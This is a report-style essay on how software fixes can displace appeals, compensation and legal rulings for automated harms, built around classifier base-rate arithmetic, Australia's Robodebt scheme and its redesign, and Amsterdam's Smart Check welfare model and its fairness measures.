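# When technical fixes replace institutional remedies for automated harms

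## Technical fixes, institutional remedies and how one displaces the other

Governments and companies use software to decide who receives a benefit, which job applicants get an interview, which posts stay online and which patients get extra care. When such a system harms people, its operator can change the software or accept a process through which people remedy the harm. Suppose a welfare office's software wrongly marks a woman's claim as fraudulent and her payments stop. Improving the software may prevent the same error for another claimant next year, but an appeal can restore her payments this week if an office exists to hear it and someone there has the authority to overrule the software.

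An operator can improve the model and offer an appeal, and many should do both. But sometimes an operator offers the better model instead of the appeal, and then the woman in the example gets nothing.

Automated harm here means harm to people from decisions or outputs that software produces at scale with little human judgement in each case. A technical fix is a change to the system itself, such as a filter, a new threshold, a retrained model or a redesigned interface, offered as the answer to such harm. An institutional remedy is an arrangement through which people make decisions, compel action or repair harm, such as liability in court, an appeal, trained staff, compensation, an enforced audit or the withdrawal of the system. Withdrawal also changes the software, but it counts as institutional because it rests on a judgement that the system should not be making these decisions. When a court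 orders a technical fix, the order is the remedy and the fix is what the operator must do to comply.

### What each response can do

*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) sorts responses to AI harms by their effect. Recourse halts a harm, repair corrects it, reparation compensates for it, and prevention stops it from occurring. Technical fixes are strongest at prevention, because one change to a threshold reaches every later case at almost no cost per person, which no appeals office can match. A fix can also halt a harm in progress. But a person whose payments were stopped still has arrears, and perhaps a debt on her file, and retraining the model clears neither. Somebody has to reopen her case. Redress, meaning what the responsible party does for people it has already harmed (repayment, compensation, a corrected decision), requires an institution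 even when a computer sends the money.

Institutions also deter harm, since an operator who expects to be held liable for wrongful accusations has a reason to look for them. And they decide who is right, which matters because the parties often disagree about whether any harm took place. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) borrows the idea of a forum from the political scientist Mark Bovens. A forum is a court, agency or other body to which an actor has an enforceable duty to explain itself, and which can question, judge and possibly punish that actor. Retraining a model may well produce a better answer, but it doesn't give a claimant a forum in which to dispute that answer.

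Institutional remedies are still not dependable. Relief for one person may not deter a systemic problem, as *Beyond Explanation* (2026) observes, and companies may evade penalties. According to *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), setting aside every decision that an unlawful system had helped to make could reopen millions of cases, many of them soundly decided, and leave claimants waiting while the agency struggled to redo them. Legislation can also provide only part of a remedy. The European Union's AI Act gives people a right to complain to an authority and a right to an explanation, but *The EU AI Act in Development Practice* (2025) points out that the Act does not guarantee them compensation.

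Even a victory in court may change little for years. Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026), in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, studied 43 disputes over automated systems. In one of them, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, people in Idaho challenged the formula that set their budgets under Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes. The state called the formula a trade secret. The plaintiffs then argued that they had no meaningful opportunity to contest cuts to their budgets, and in 2017 they won a court order to replace the formula. Idaho had still not fully put the replacement in place by 2026.

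### Why a good classifier can flag mostly innocent people

Many automated harms start with a classifier, a model that sorts items or people into categories such as "violates the rules" or "investigate". Typically the classifier computes a score for each person, and the system flags everyone whose score exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more of the guilty but also flags more of the innocent. In a given population, the number of innocent people flagged depends on the false positive rate, which is the share of innocent people the system flags, and the base rate, which is the share of the population that has the property the system looks for.

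Suppose a welfare office has 10,000 recipients, 2% of whom commit fraud. Its classifier catches 90% of the fraud and has a false positive rate of 5%.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committed fraud | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Did nothing wrong | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

Of the 670 people on the investigators' list, 490 (73%) are innocent. In general, the share of people on the list who are innocent is *f*(1 − *b*) / [*f*(1 − *b*) + *tb*], where *b* is the base rate, *t* is the share of real cases the classifier catches and *f* is the false positive rate.

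This classifier is right about 9,490 people out of 10,000, and a vendor could honestly advertise it as 95% accurate. The bad result occurs because fraud is rare, not because the classifier is broken. If 20% of recipients were cheating, the same classifier would flag 1,800 guilty people and 400 innocent ones, so only 18% of those flagged would be innocent.

Now suppose engineers halve the false positive rate without missing any more of the real cases. The list then holds 245 innocent people and 180 guilty ones, so 58% of the people on it are still innocent. To get that share below half, the engineers would have to bring the false positive rate under about 1.8%. The improvement is worth having because it spares 245 people a false accusation, but the other 245 still need someone to hear their cases.

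The harm a false flag does to someone depends on what the office does next. A phone call from a caseworker is a nuisance, while an automatic stop to payments can mean missed rent. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) make the same point about hiring and criminal justice in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*. When an employer screens résumés, a false positive creates a little extra work at the interview stage, while a false negative shuts a candidate out. In criminal justice, a false positive can keep a person locked up. Statistics computed on the classifier cannot settle which error matters more.

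Arithmetic of this kind can also become an excuse. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum listed "bugs" among the barriers to accountability for computer systems, because programmers could pass off errors as inevitable, leaving nobody accountable. Cooper and colleagues argue that machine learning makes this defence more plausible, since some misclassification is inherent in statistical models. In their example, the developers of a skin cancer detector with an expected accuracy of 94% can describe any particular mistake as one they had predicted. This may be true of the patients as a group, but it leaves a misdiagnosed patient without an answer.

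### Weinberg's case for the technological fix

The hope that engineering can replace slower social work is much older than machine learning. According to *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix* (Johnston, 2018), Weinberg, a physicist who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, coined the term "technological fix" in 1965. The best-known statement of the idea is his December 1966 essay *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?* (Weinberg, 1966), in which he asked how far one could get round social problems by turning them into technological ones. He used "social engineering" to mean the legal, moral, educational and organisational devices that change how people behave.

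His reasons were practical. He thought social problems exist because many people act in ways that are bad for society, so solving one means persuading many people. An engineering project requires far fewer decisions. He admired the consumer advocate Ralph Nader's remark that safer cars would reduce traffic deaths faster, and probably more surely, than a campaign for careful driving. A fix accepts people as they are and works in the short term. It also gives reformers more options and, perhaps most important in his view, more time.

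Weinberg conceded that technological fixes tend to be "incomplete and metastable" and to replace one social problem with another, and that technology "will never replace social engineering". He conceded less in a later exchange with the sociologists Eugene Burns and Kenneth Studer, which Johnston recounts. Weinberg answered that social fixes also have harmful side effects, and that they go wrong more often than technological ones precisely because they address the underlying problem. The Idaho litigation lends his argument some support, at least as a warning against comparing a real technical fix with an ideal institutional remedy.

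The Watts riots of August 1965 in Los Angeles began after the police treated a Black motorist harshly. Two days after the riots ended, Weinberg wrote to a science adviser of President Johnson to suggest air-conditioning slum dwellings, because riots seemed to happen in the hottest weather. He soon had an estimate of $40 million for about 150,000 homes. He hoped cooler homes would make riots less likely for long enough to give "more profound social changes" a chance. They might have, but the proposal treated a grievance about policing and poverty as a problem of temperature, and it didn't require anyone to pursue those changes in the meantime.

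Burns and Studer accepted safer cars and the polio vaccine, which served values people already held, but complained that Weinberg's approach confined him mainly to "second-order" problems, those caused by earlier technological fixes. Automated harms are nearly all second-order. An office installs software to save labour or catch fraud, the software harms people, and somebody proposes to repair it. A technical fix is more apt here than it was in Watts, because the fault may really lie in the code. But the party proposing the fix is usually the one that caused the harm and may owe money for it. Daniel Sarewitz and Richard Nelson later drew up rules for judging when a fix is likely to work, which are more useful for comparing cases than for defining them.

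### Three forms of substitution

Substitution occurs when a technical fix takes the place of an institutional remedy, delays it, or narrows what it covers.

The plainest form of displacement is replacement. The operator changes the system and treats the matter as closed, and the people the system harmed get no hearing or payment.

In cases of delay, the institution still offers a remedy but makes the technical fix first. Weinberg said that such fixes buy time, but the people harmed spend that time waiting for the remedy. Pi and colleagues found a pattern they call strategic concession and delay, in which institutions made minor adjustments and left flawed systems largely in place, or spent years carrying out court-ordered reforms. Not all delay is strategic, since an operator may be unable to say whom it has harmed until its engineers have found the fault. The test for any delay is whether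 people could have had the remedy sooner.

Narrowing is harder to spot, since everyone appears to agree that there was a harm and that somebody has dealt with it. The parties come to describe the harm as whatever the fix can measure. Selbst and colleagues call this "closure by redefinition of the problem", a term from the sociology of technology. Their legal example is the 80% guideline that American regulators use to screen for discrimination in hiring, which computer scientists have turned into a formula. In law the guideline is only a first step. A court then asks whether the employer's test is related to the job, and whether the employer refused an equally effective alternative that discriminated less. A developer who builds in the 80% figure has covered only the first step but may believe that the legal question is settled.

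According to Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, standard practice is still to pick one measure of fairness, compute it as a single number on test data and compare that number with a fixed threshold. A model can pass this test while it applies different rules to different groups, if a bias against a group on one feature cancels a bias in its favour on another. Any such number becomes a compliance metric once an operator, court or regulator uses it to judge whether a fix has worked.

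Narrowing stems from what Selbst and colleagues call the solutionism trap, the failure to see that "the best solution to a problem may not involve technology". Designers who start with a model can improve it by accounting for more of its context, but this process never leads them to ask whether they should build it. The paper's main example is software that estimates whether a defendant will miss a court date. Selbst and colleagues want designers to compare such a tool with the existing human process and with policies that would make it unnecessary, such as releasing people charged with non-violent crimes by default. They think a technical starting point is most likely to fail where people still disagree about what fairness means, or where the situation is too complex to model. Their argument is conceptual and draws mostly on one kind of court software, and they do not estimate how often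 designers fall into the trap. They also do not reject the tools outright, since a designer may conclude after the comparison that the software is the fairest option available.

An operator can also compensate people without fixing the system, which leaves others exposed to the same error. In Arkansas, an algorithm cut home-care hours for nearly half of the Medicaid recipients it assessed. Pi and colleagues report that the state granted back pay but resisted auditing or withdrawing the algorithm. The state abandoned the system only after lawsuits and public outcry.

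It is hard to say how often technical fixes displace institutional remedies. *What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) provides the largest count of responses, covering 1,060 incidents in a public repository of AI controversies. The responsible party made a public statement in 51% of them. Design changes followed in 10.6%, compensation in 6.1% and the discontinuation of a product or feature in 4.4%. Companies made 109 of the 112 design changes, typically at their own discretion and without outside oversight. The repository relies mostly on news reports, so it misses undisclosed settlements and repairs. A language model did most of the coding and agreed with human coders on 87% of actions, which is too low to put much weight on the difference between the rates of design changes and compensation. The figures suggest that most reported incidents lead to neither a redesign nor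 a payment, but they cannot show that a redesign replaced a payment in any given incident.

Studying how technical fixes displace institutional remedies requires case histories. In this report, a case of substitution has a documented harm, an institutional remedy that was available or demanded, and a technical change that the operator adopted instead of the remedy or before it. Two of the cases below do not fully meet this definition. They are included for contrast, because it is hard to judge what a fix displaced without also looking at episodes in which fix and remedy did not compete in the same way.

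The same test applies to the newest systems, including chatbots. An alignment technique is a method for making an AI model behave as its developers intend, such as training it on human feedback or written principles, or screening its inputs and outputs with safety classifiers. A company that responds to a harm with one of these is still offering a technical fix, and people the model has already harmed may need a remedy that further training can't provide.

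## Robodebt: a redesigned website in place of a ruling on legality

From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government used an automated scheme known as Robodebt to claim back welfare benefits it believed it had overpaid. The scheme inferred people's fortnightly earnings from annual tax records, but the law did not allow the government to base a debt on that inference alone. Government lawyers had pointed out this problem before the scheme began. After newspapers reported many complaints in early 2017, the government redesigned the website and the letters but kept the calculation for almost three more years.

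The central step in Robodebt's calculation was a division, far simpler than the model Amsterdam later trained to select welfare applications for investigation. Anyone who knew the benefit rules could see the fault.

### How the scheme raised a debt

The Department of Human Services ran Centrelink, which pays benefits. The Department of Social Services was responsible for benefits policy and law. The Australian Taxation Office held the income figures that employers reported.

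In *Centrelink’s automated debt raising and recovery system* (2017), Richard Glenn, then the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, described how the procedure had changed. The Ombudsman investigates complaints about federal agencies. Since 2004, Human Services had been comparing the tax office's figures with the earnings that benefit recipients declared. It found about 300,000 discrepancies a year but had enough staff to investigate only about 20,000, so it chose those that looked riskiest. A compliance officer would ask the person for payslips. If these did not arrive or did not settle the matter, the officer used a legal power to obtain payroll records from the employer, then entered the pay for each fortnight into a debt calculator. Staff could spread an annual figure across the year only after trying "every possible means of obtaining the actual income information".

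Under the new scheme, the software sent the person a letter about the discrepancy and gave her 21 days to go online and confirm or correct the tax office's figure. If she didn't respond, or accepted the annual total, the software divided her income evenly over the period her employer said she had worked. If she entered her pay for only some fortnights, it averaged the rest. It then recalculated her benefits, often added a 10% recovery fee, and issued a debt notice. Human Services could pass the debt to a collection agency or take the money from her later benefits, her tax refund or her bank account.

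Staff no longer asked employers for records. This was one of the main savings, and it allowed Human Services to plan about 783,000 interventions for 2016–17, roughly 39 times the old number. The department had introduced the new approach in July 2015, when staff began applying it by hand to 100,000 cases, and fully automated it in September 2016.

By dropping the checks, the project moved the burden of proof and, in Glenn's words, "shifted complex fact finding and data entry functions" from the department to the individual. The scheme covered income from as far back as 2010–11, although the department's website had told people to keep employment records for only six months. By 2016 some employers had closed, changed hands or lost their old payroll files.

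Human Services also had reason to expect that many people would not reply. In a 2015 pilot, only 40% of recipients contacted the department after the first letter, and half of those chose to proceed on the tax office's figures. The new design made averaging the default instead of a last resort, and at those rates the department would use the annual income total to decide up to four in five cases.

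### What averaging does to a year's income

Australian law tests income fortnight by fortnight, so a person who earns nothing in one fortnight is entitled to the full benefit for it, whatever they earned earlier in the year.

Suppose a man earns $13,000 in the first half of the tax year, then loses his job and draws unemployment benefit in the second half. He correctly reports no earnings while on benefit, but his former employer has told the tax office that he worked there all year. The software divides $13,000 by 26 and assigns him $500 of income in every fortnight, including the 13 in which he earned nothing. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above $100 a fortnight.

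| | What happened | What averaging assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Income in each fortnight on benefit | $0 | $500 |
| Reduction in benefit per fortnight | $0 | 0.5 × ($500 − $100) = $200 |
| Overpayment across 13 fortnights | $0 | $2,600 |

The man owes nothing, but he receives a bill for $2,600.

Much the same thing happened to a woman Glenn calls Ms H. She left a job in November 2010, moved, claimed unemployment benefit and told Centrelink that she had stopped working. The tax office's data showed her in the job for the whole financial year. In 2016 the software averaged her pay across that year, and Centrelink billed her $5,874.53. The business had since changed owners several times and she could not get payslips from it. When she asked whether Centrelink could contact the employer, an officer told her this was her responsibility. A debt collector had already demanded the money. Staff cancelled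 the debt in January 2017. Centrelink had contacted the employer in December 2010 and had recorded her leaving date in its files.

Averaging can also err in the recipient's favour. Under the same made-up rule, a woman who draws benefit all year and earns $1,000 in every second fortnight should lose $450 of benefit in each of those 13 fortnights, or $5,850 in all. Averaging treats her as earning $500 in all 26 fortnights and reduces her benefit by $5,200, which is $650 too little. The people it overcharges are typically those who moved between work and benefits, for whom unemployment benefit largely exists. When Glenn asked, Human Services had not modelled how many debts averaging would overstate and how many it would understate.

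Software calculated that six of the complainants in his case studies owed $20,597 between them. After staff reassessed the cases, usually with payslips or other details of the person's earnings, the total was $1,717. These people had complained, so they are not a fair sample of everyone who received a debt notice. One of them, Ms C, had agreed to pay $500 at once and $80 a week towards a debt of $4,386.09, which staff later cut to $507.55. She wrote to a minister that she had lost her job because of the stress and had been having suicidal thoughts.

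### The response in early 2017

On 7 January 2017 the journalist Peter Martin explained the averaging error in the *Sydney Morning Herald*. He added that staff under the old system had needed evidence before issuing a debt notice, and that issuing one without evidence would break the law. The prime minister forwarded the article to the minister for human services.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people involved in the scheme, reconstructs what officials did that month. The senior official in charge of the rollout recalled proposing, on about 4 January, that the department declare a major incident and check whether the scheme's original assumptions still held. She said her superior angrily dismissed the idea. On 9 January officials met the minister. One official recalled that they discussed the online portal, the letters and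 customers' experience, and that the minister asked for refinements. He said nobody discussed the scheme's legal basis, except to remark that it had operated this way for a long time.

Human Services paused the scheme in January and began improving it. It brought in the government's Digital Transformation Agency, which it had not consulted on the original design, and the redesign team tested its changes with 26 customers. The new letters included the compliance helpline's number, which the old ones had left out. People could log in without a general government account and enter figures from bank statements if they had no payslips. They had 28 days from receiving the letter to respond, and the first letter and first reminder came by registered post. Human Services also stopped automatically charging the recovery fee to people who told it that personal circumstances had affected their reporting.

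Some of the changes were institutional. A compliance officer now took over when someone disputed any part of the assessment, and the department agreed to suspend recovery during an internal review. Ms H might have avoided months of trouble if these changes had been made a year earlier. But the software still averaged the income of anyone who did not respond or who accepted the tax office's total.

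Glenn published his report in April. He concluded that the debts were "accurate, based on the information which is available to [Human Services] at the time". But the department had stopped collecting the information that would have shown many debts to be wrong. He criticised the letters, the website's usability, staff training and the planning of the rollout, and made eight recommendations.

Two of these were about wording. Glenn wanted the letters and the screens to explain averaging and to warn people that an averaged debt might be less accurate, especially if their income had fluctuated. Human Services would still use averaging to raise debts, but it would tell people that the result might be wrong.

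Most of the other recommendations involved staff. Glenn asked for manual reassessment of some recovery fees, a properly resourced helpline, better training, and staff help for more vulnerable people, including phone calls to those who did not answer letters. He also wanted Human Services to use its legal powers to obtain records from an employer or bank when a person had tried and failed to get them. This recommendation came closest to fixing the fault because it would have restored the check that the scheme had removed, but only for people who contacted the department for help. Finally, he recommended evaluating the scheme before expanding it and considering how to reduce the risk of collecting too much. Glenn did not ask Human Services to stop averaging or to obtain an authoritative ruling on whether it was lawful.

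Glenn took some reassurance from the fact that in about 20% of cases, the person contacted the department, explained the discrepancy and ended up with no debt. Journalists had called this an error rate. Glenn rightly objected that a letter asking for an explanation is not an error, and noted that the share had been about the same under the old manual process. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because the old process dealt with the 20,000 riskiest cases, while the new one worked through the rest, where more people should have had an innocent explanation. Glenn acknowledged in a footnote that the later cases might include more that were not debts. If the share who cleared themselves did not rise, one possible reason is that some people with a good explanation never managed to give it. The figure was also weak as a compliance metric because it left out every wrong debt that nobody challenged.

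### Why a better website could not make the debts lawful

A clearer website encourages more people to enter their actual pay, and a debt calculated from actual pay may be sound, so the redesign could reduce the number of unlawful debts. It could not make the remaining ones lawful, because they relied on annual income, which does not prove what a person earned in any particular fortnight.

Terry Carney, a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed decisions about benefits, had given this answer a month before Glenn published. On 8 March 2017 he decided the case of a person whom Centrelink had billed $7,452 on the basis of averaged income. In reasoning quoted by the National Anti-Corruption Commission, he held that averaging could at most raise enough doubt about past payments to justify the department in using its powers of enquiry. It was too uncertain to establish that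 a debt existed, or how large it was. The burden of proof was on Centrelink, not the recipient. A week later, in another decision, the tribunal questioned whether averaging complied with the Social Security Act. By 19 April officials were compiling a list of ten online-scheme debts that the tribunal had set aside, though some of those decisions may have rested on new evidence about earnings.

Lawyers at Human Services reviewed Carney's decision and advised against an appeal because it contained no error of law. According to a later internal summary, the tribunal's second tier "would not decide differently". Human Services accepted the result for that claimant and kept averaging other people's incomes. One manager had worried, about a different loss, that leaving such decisions uncontested would "open up Pandora's box". That did not happen, because each decision settled only one person's debt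 and nobody required the department to apply the reasoning to anyone else. If the department had appealed and lost, the ruling would have been much harder to confine to a single case.

Officials defended averaging by saying that staff had used it since the early 1980s and that Human Services now used it only as a last resort, when a person failed to supply details. This defence had some merit, because a benefits agency can't let people escape a genuine debt by ignoring its letters. In January 2017 a lawyer at Social Services also advised that averaging could be lawful in such circumstances, though she gave the advice "on a general basis" and without knowing what information Human Services was using. But Human Services could have asked the employer, as it used to, and had chosen not to because asking was expensive. The government expected the package of measures that included Robodebt to save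 $1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt itself. Restoring the enquiries would have made many more of the debts lawful, but it would also have removed much of the reason for automating them.

The redesigned website therefore mainly delayed a ruling on legality, and narrowing the complaints made the delay possible. Complaints that people did not owe the money became complaints about confusing letters, long phone queues and a poor website, all of which Human Services could fix. A ruling on legality would probably have meant withdrawing the calculation.

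### Whether the Ombudsman failed or was deceived

In 2017, the Ombudsman was the outsider best placed to force an answer on whether Robodebt was legal, but his report left the question open. Officials had tried to influence it. When his office sent Human Services an outline in January, one manager told colleagues that they had a "great opportunity to effectively co-write the report". Another official wanted to remove "problem areas", particularly the sections on accuracy and fairness.

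In late 2014 lawyers at Social Services warned that income averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. In February 2015 Human Services told two ministers that, according to Social Services, the scheme would need a change in the law. Within weeks the proposal for Cabinet said that no legislation was necessary and did not mention averaging. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officials while the proposal was being prepared.

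On 19 February 2017 the Ombudsman's office asked Social Services for any legal advice it had received about averaging. Two of the department's lawyers thought the 2014 advice fell within the request, and a first draft of the reply included it. The reply Social Services sent on 23 February contained only the favourable advice from 2017. The Commission concluded that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary, had probably made or ordered the change.

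The investigators noticed the gap because they had seen the February 2015 briefing, which referred to a change in the law, so they asked again. On 1 March Social Services sent both pieces of advice with an explanation that Wilson had approved. It said that Human Services had adjusted the scheme to meet the legal concerns, so legislation was no longer necessary. The Commission found this account false and misleading, and concluded that Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman. It did not refer her or Withnell for prosecution, because too little of the evidence would be admissible in a criminal court. It cleared the other four people.

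Officials deceived the Ombudsman, or at least tried to. The Royal Commission into the scheme later went further and found that his report was the result of deception. Evidence published in 2026 complicates that finding. A draft of the report dated 10 March 2017 contained an appendix in which the Ombudsman's own staff described precisely how averaging worked, identified its deficiencies and concluded that statute did not authorise it. They wrote this after receiving the misleading explanation, so it had evidently not persuaded them. Someone removed the appendix before publication, and the National Anti-Corruption Commission found no explanation why.

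The published version still contained much of the argument. Glenn wrote that the law applied a fortnightly test and that tax data normally lacked the detail to assess fortnightly entitlement. He also quoted the department's own guideline, which required staff to have evidence that a legally recoverable debt existed. He did not say that debts without such evidence were unlawful. Senior people in his office may have believed the false assurances more than the staff who drafted the appendix did, or they may have thought that legality was a question for the courts. There is no direct evidence for either explanation. Based on what is now public, the office was lied to, but it also failed to publish what it had worked out itself.

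The Ombudsman's report avoided the question of whether the scheme was lawful, and it then helped to keep that question from being reopened. Human Services resumed the scheme after the report appeared. In October 2017, officials briefed the department's new head and cited the Ombudsman's finding as "providing reassurance that debt calculations were consistent with the previous manual process". She later testified that nothing brought to her attention at that time had led her to doubt that the scheme was lawful.

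### From the redesign to compensation

In July 2017 the barrister Peter Hanks gave the main lecture at a national conference on administrative law. He argued that raising debts by averaging was inconsistent with the Social Security Act, criticised the Ombudsman for not addressing this, and suggested that someone test the matter in the Federal Court. Nine Human Services officers had registered for the conference. The department's chief lawyer reported Hanks's criticisms to its head and noted that none were new.

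More than two years later, in September 2019, the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, advised that aspects of the averaging process did not comply with the law. Recipients filed a class action on 19 November, and the scheme ended that month. The government later cancelled the debts it had based on averaging and promised to repay the money it had collected on them.

In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the Federal Court judge Beach (2026) reports that the Commonwealth unlawfully asserted debts of at least $1.763 billion against about 433,000 people and recovered about $751 million from about 381,000 of them. His figures do not separate debts raised before the 2017 redesign from those raised after it, so the financial cost of the delay is unknown. He quotes the Royal Commission's finding that the scheme's "unfairness, probable illegality and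 cruelty became apparent" at the start of 2017, and that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised it then.

Compensation took much longer than refunds. A first settlement in 2021 provided about $112 million. The government set up the Royal Commission in 2022, and it reported in July 2023. It made public thousands of documents, many of which the claimants had not seen when they settled. These documents gave them grounds to allege misfeasance in public office, a civil wrong that requires officials to have known they were acting unlawfully or to have been recklessly indifferent to whether they were. On 23 June 2026 Beach set aside the orders approving the first settlement and approved a second, for up to $475 million in additional compensation. Because the parties settled, no court has tried the misfeasance claim.

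People who repaid money on an averaged debt can generally take a fixed payment of $1,750 or ask for an individual assessment, which allows up to $50,000 for a recognised psychiatric illness. The settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt materially contributed to that death.

The remedy also has gaps. A litigation funder will receive $35 million of the $475 million. Unlike the first settlement, the second required claimants to register, and about 116,000 did. One objector warned that the most vulnerable people were unlikely to realise they had to register. The administrators expect to make the fixed payments by February 2027 and to finish paying the individually assessed claims by the end of July 2028, more than eleven years after Human Services redesigned the website.

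## Amsterdam: a debiased model for selecting welfare applications to investigate

In 2019 the city of Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a machine-learning model to choose which welfare applications its investigators should examine. A test in 2022 showed that the model wrongly flagged migrants more often than other applicants, so the city's data scientists adjusted the training data until most of the gap disappeared. In a live pilot in 2023 the model wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often instead, and the city withdrew it. An advisory council of welfare recipients and their advocates had asked the city to stop the project twenty months earlier.

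Amsterdam's officials tested their method repeatedly, whereas the officials behind Robodebt had avoided finding out whether theirs was sound. Amsterdam had good reason to be careful. From 2013 the Dutch tax authorities used an algorithm to flag possibly fraudulent childcare benefit claims, and it gave people without Dutch nationality higher risk scores. According to Amnesty International, the authorities suspended the benefits of the parents it selected, and the civil servants reviewing their cases had no information about why a score was high. Families fell into debt and some lost their homes. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) recounts that the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents and that the government resigned over the affair in 2021. Amsterdam had also once used a scorecard that counted education, neighbourhood,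 parenthood and gender as risk factors. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, said it now wanted to show residents that "we do good and we do fair".

### How Smart Check scored an application

A caseworker reviewed each welfare application and sent doubtful ones to the investigations department. Investigators could demand bank records, summon the applicant to city hall or visit her home unannounced, and she might not be paid until they had finished. According to Bodaar's figures, they found no wrongdoing in more than half of these cases.

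The city wanted Smart Check to take over the first screening, hoping to investigate fewer applicants and find errors in a larger share of their applications. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the purpose was to keep people out of debt, since recipients must repay any money they were not entitled to. The city projected savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 fewer people facing debt collection.

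Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine. This type of model learns a separate curve for each feature, which shows how much a given value raises or lowers the score, and then adds up the contributions. An official can therefore see what pushed an applicant's score up, which the reviewers in the childcare scandal could not. Smart Check used 15 features, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefit claims and number of registered addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and also postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to the investigations department. There, according to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the national Algorithm Register, one employee checked whether the application merited investigation, a second investigated it, and a third, from the department that pays benefits, made the decision.

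The training data came from about 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that examined the model, found that more than half of these cases were labelled "investigation worthy", although caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the city's recipients. It also found that the label was partly a matter of opinion, as the city admitted, and covered honest mistakes as well as fraud. Because the data included only people whom staff had already chosen to investigate, the model had no information about errors that staff had overlooked.

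### Four measures of fairness

European data protection law prevented the city from handing over individual records, so Lighthouse sent its tests to city officials, who ran them and returned the totals. The totals can be used to compare applicants with and without Dutch nationality under the original model, but the result depends on which fraction one compares.

| Measure | What it divides | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
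|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Everyone flagged, by everyone in the group | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| False positive share | People wrongly flagged, by everyone in the group | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| False positive rate | People wrongly flagged, by everyone not worth investigating | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| False discovery rate | People wrongly flagged, by everyone flagged | 33.33% | 39.60% |

A model is fair by one of these measures if the two groups have the same percentage. Smart Check was harder on non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures but harder on Dutch applicants by the false discovery rate, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake.

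We can calculate the base rates from the second and third measures. Wrongly flagged people made up 17.68% of all non-Dutch applicants and 43.88% of the non-Dutch applicants not worth investigating. Applicants not worth investigating therefore made up 17.68 / 43.88, or about 40%, of the non-Dutch group, so the base rate was about 60%. For Dutch applicants, the same division gives 13.70 / 25.86, or about 53%, so the base rate was about 47%. With these figures, we can work out what happened to every 1,000 applicants in each group.

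| Per 1,000 applicants | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Worth investigating, flagged | 354 | 209 |
| Worth investigating, missed | 243 | 261 |
| Not worth investigating, flagged | 177 | 137 |
| Not worth investigating, left alone | 226 | 393 |

These base rates describe the labels in one dataset. They don't show that 60% of the city's non-Dutch applicants had done something wrong. If staff were quicker to label non-Dutch applicants' applications suspicious, part of the difference between 60% and 47% comes from how staff labeled them.

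The city chose to equalise the false positive share, the percentage of each group wrongly flagged. It wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups, and it thought the false discovery rate reflected the model's efficiency more than its effect on vulnerable people. That is a reasonable choice, but when base rates differ, it gives blameless people in different groups different chances of being flagged. Suppose the city had wrongly flagged exactly 15% of each group. Because a smaller share of the non-Dutch applicants were blameless, a blameless non-Dutch applicant would have had a 37% chance of being flagged, compared with 28% for a blameless Dutch applicant.

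One could also argue for comparing how often the model missed errors in each group. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that equal false negative rates may matter most for a screening test that only triggers a second look, whereas equal false positive rates matter for decisions such as detention. Smart Check falls between the two, since its second look could include a home visit. The original model missed about 41% of the non-Dutch cases worth investigating and 56% of the Dutch ones. A missed error can also harm the applicant by turning into a debt later.

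### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Researchers worked out the mathematics of such disagreements during a dispute about COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have received a high-risk score. The vendor, Northpointe, answered that defendants rated high-risk reoffended at about the same rate in both groups. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) showed that both findings could be true of the same score, and that some imbalance of this kind was unavoidable when the two groups reoffended at different rates.

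The argument rests on an identity that holds for any classifier. If *b* is the base rate, *t* the share of real cases the classifier catches, *d* the false discovery rate and *f* the false positive rate, then

*f* = [*b* / (1 − *b*)] × [*d* / (1 − *d*)] × *t*.

For Amsterdam's non-Dutch applicants this is 1.48 × 0.50 × 0.59, or about 0.44, and for Dutch applicants 0.89 × 0.66 × 0.44, or about 0.26. If two groups have different base rates and the same *d*, the first factor differs between them while the second is the same. So *f* and *t* cannot both be equal across the groups, unless the classifier never flags anyone wrongly or never catches a real case.

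*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved a related result for scores. It set three conditions: a score of 0.7, for example, should mean a 70% chance of having the property in each group; people who have the property should receive the same average score in each group; and so should people who lack it. All three can hold only if the groups' base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. The proof doesn't depend on how the scores are made, so it applies to human judgement as much as to software.

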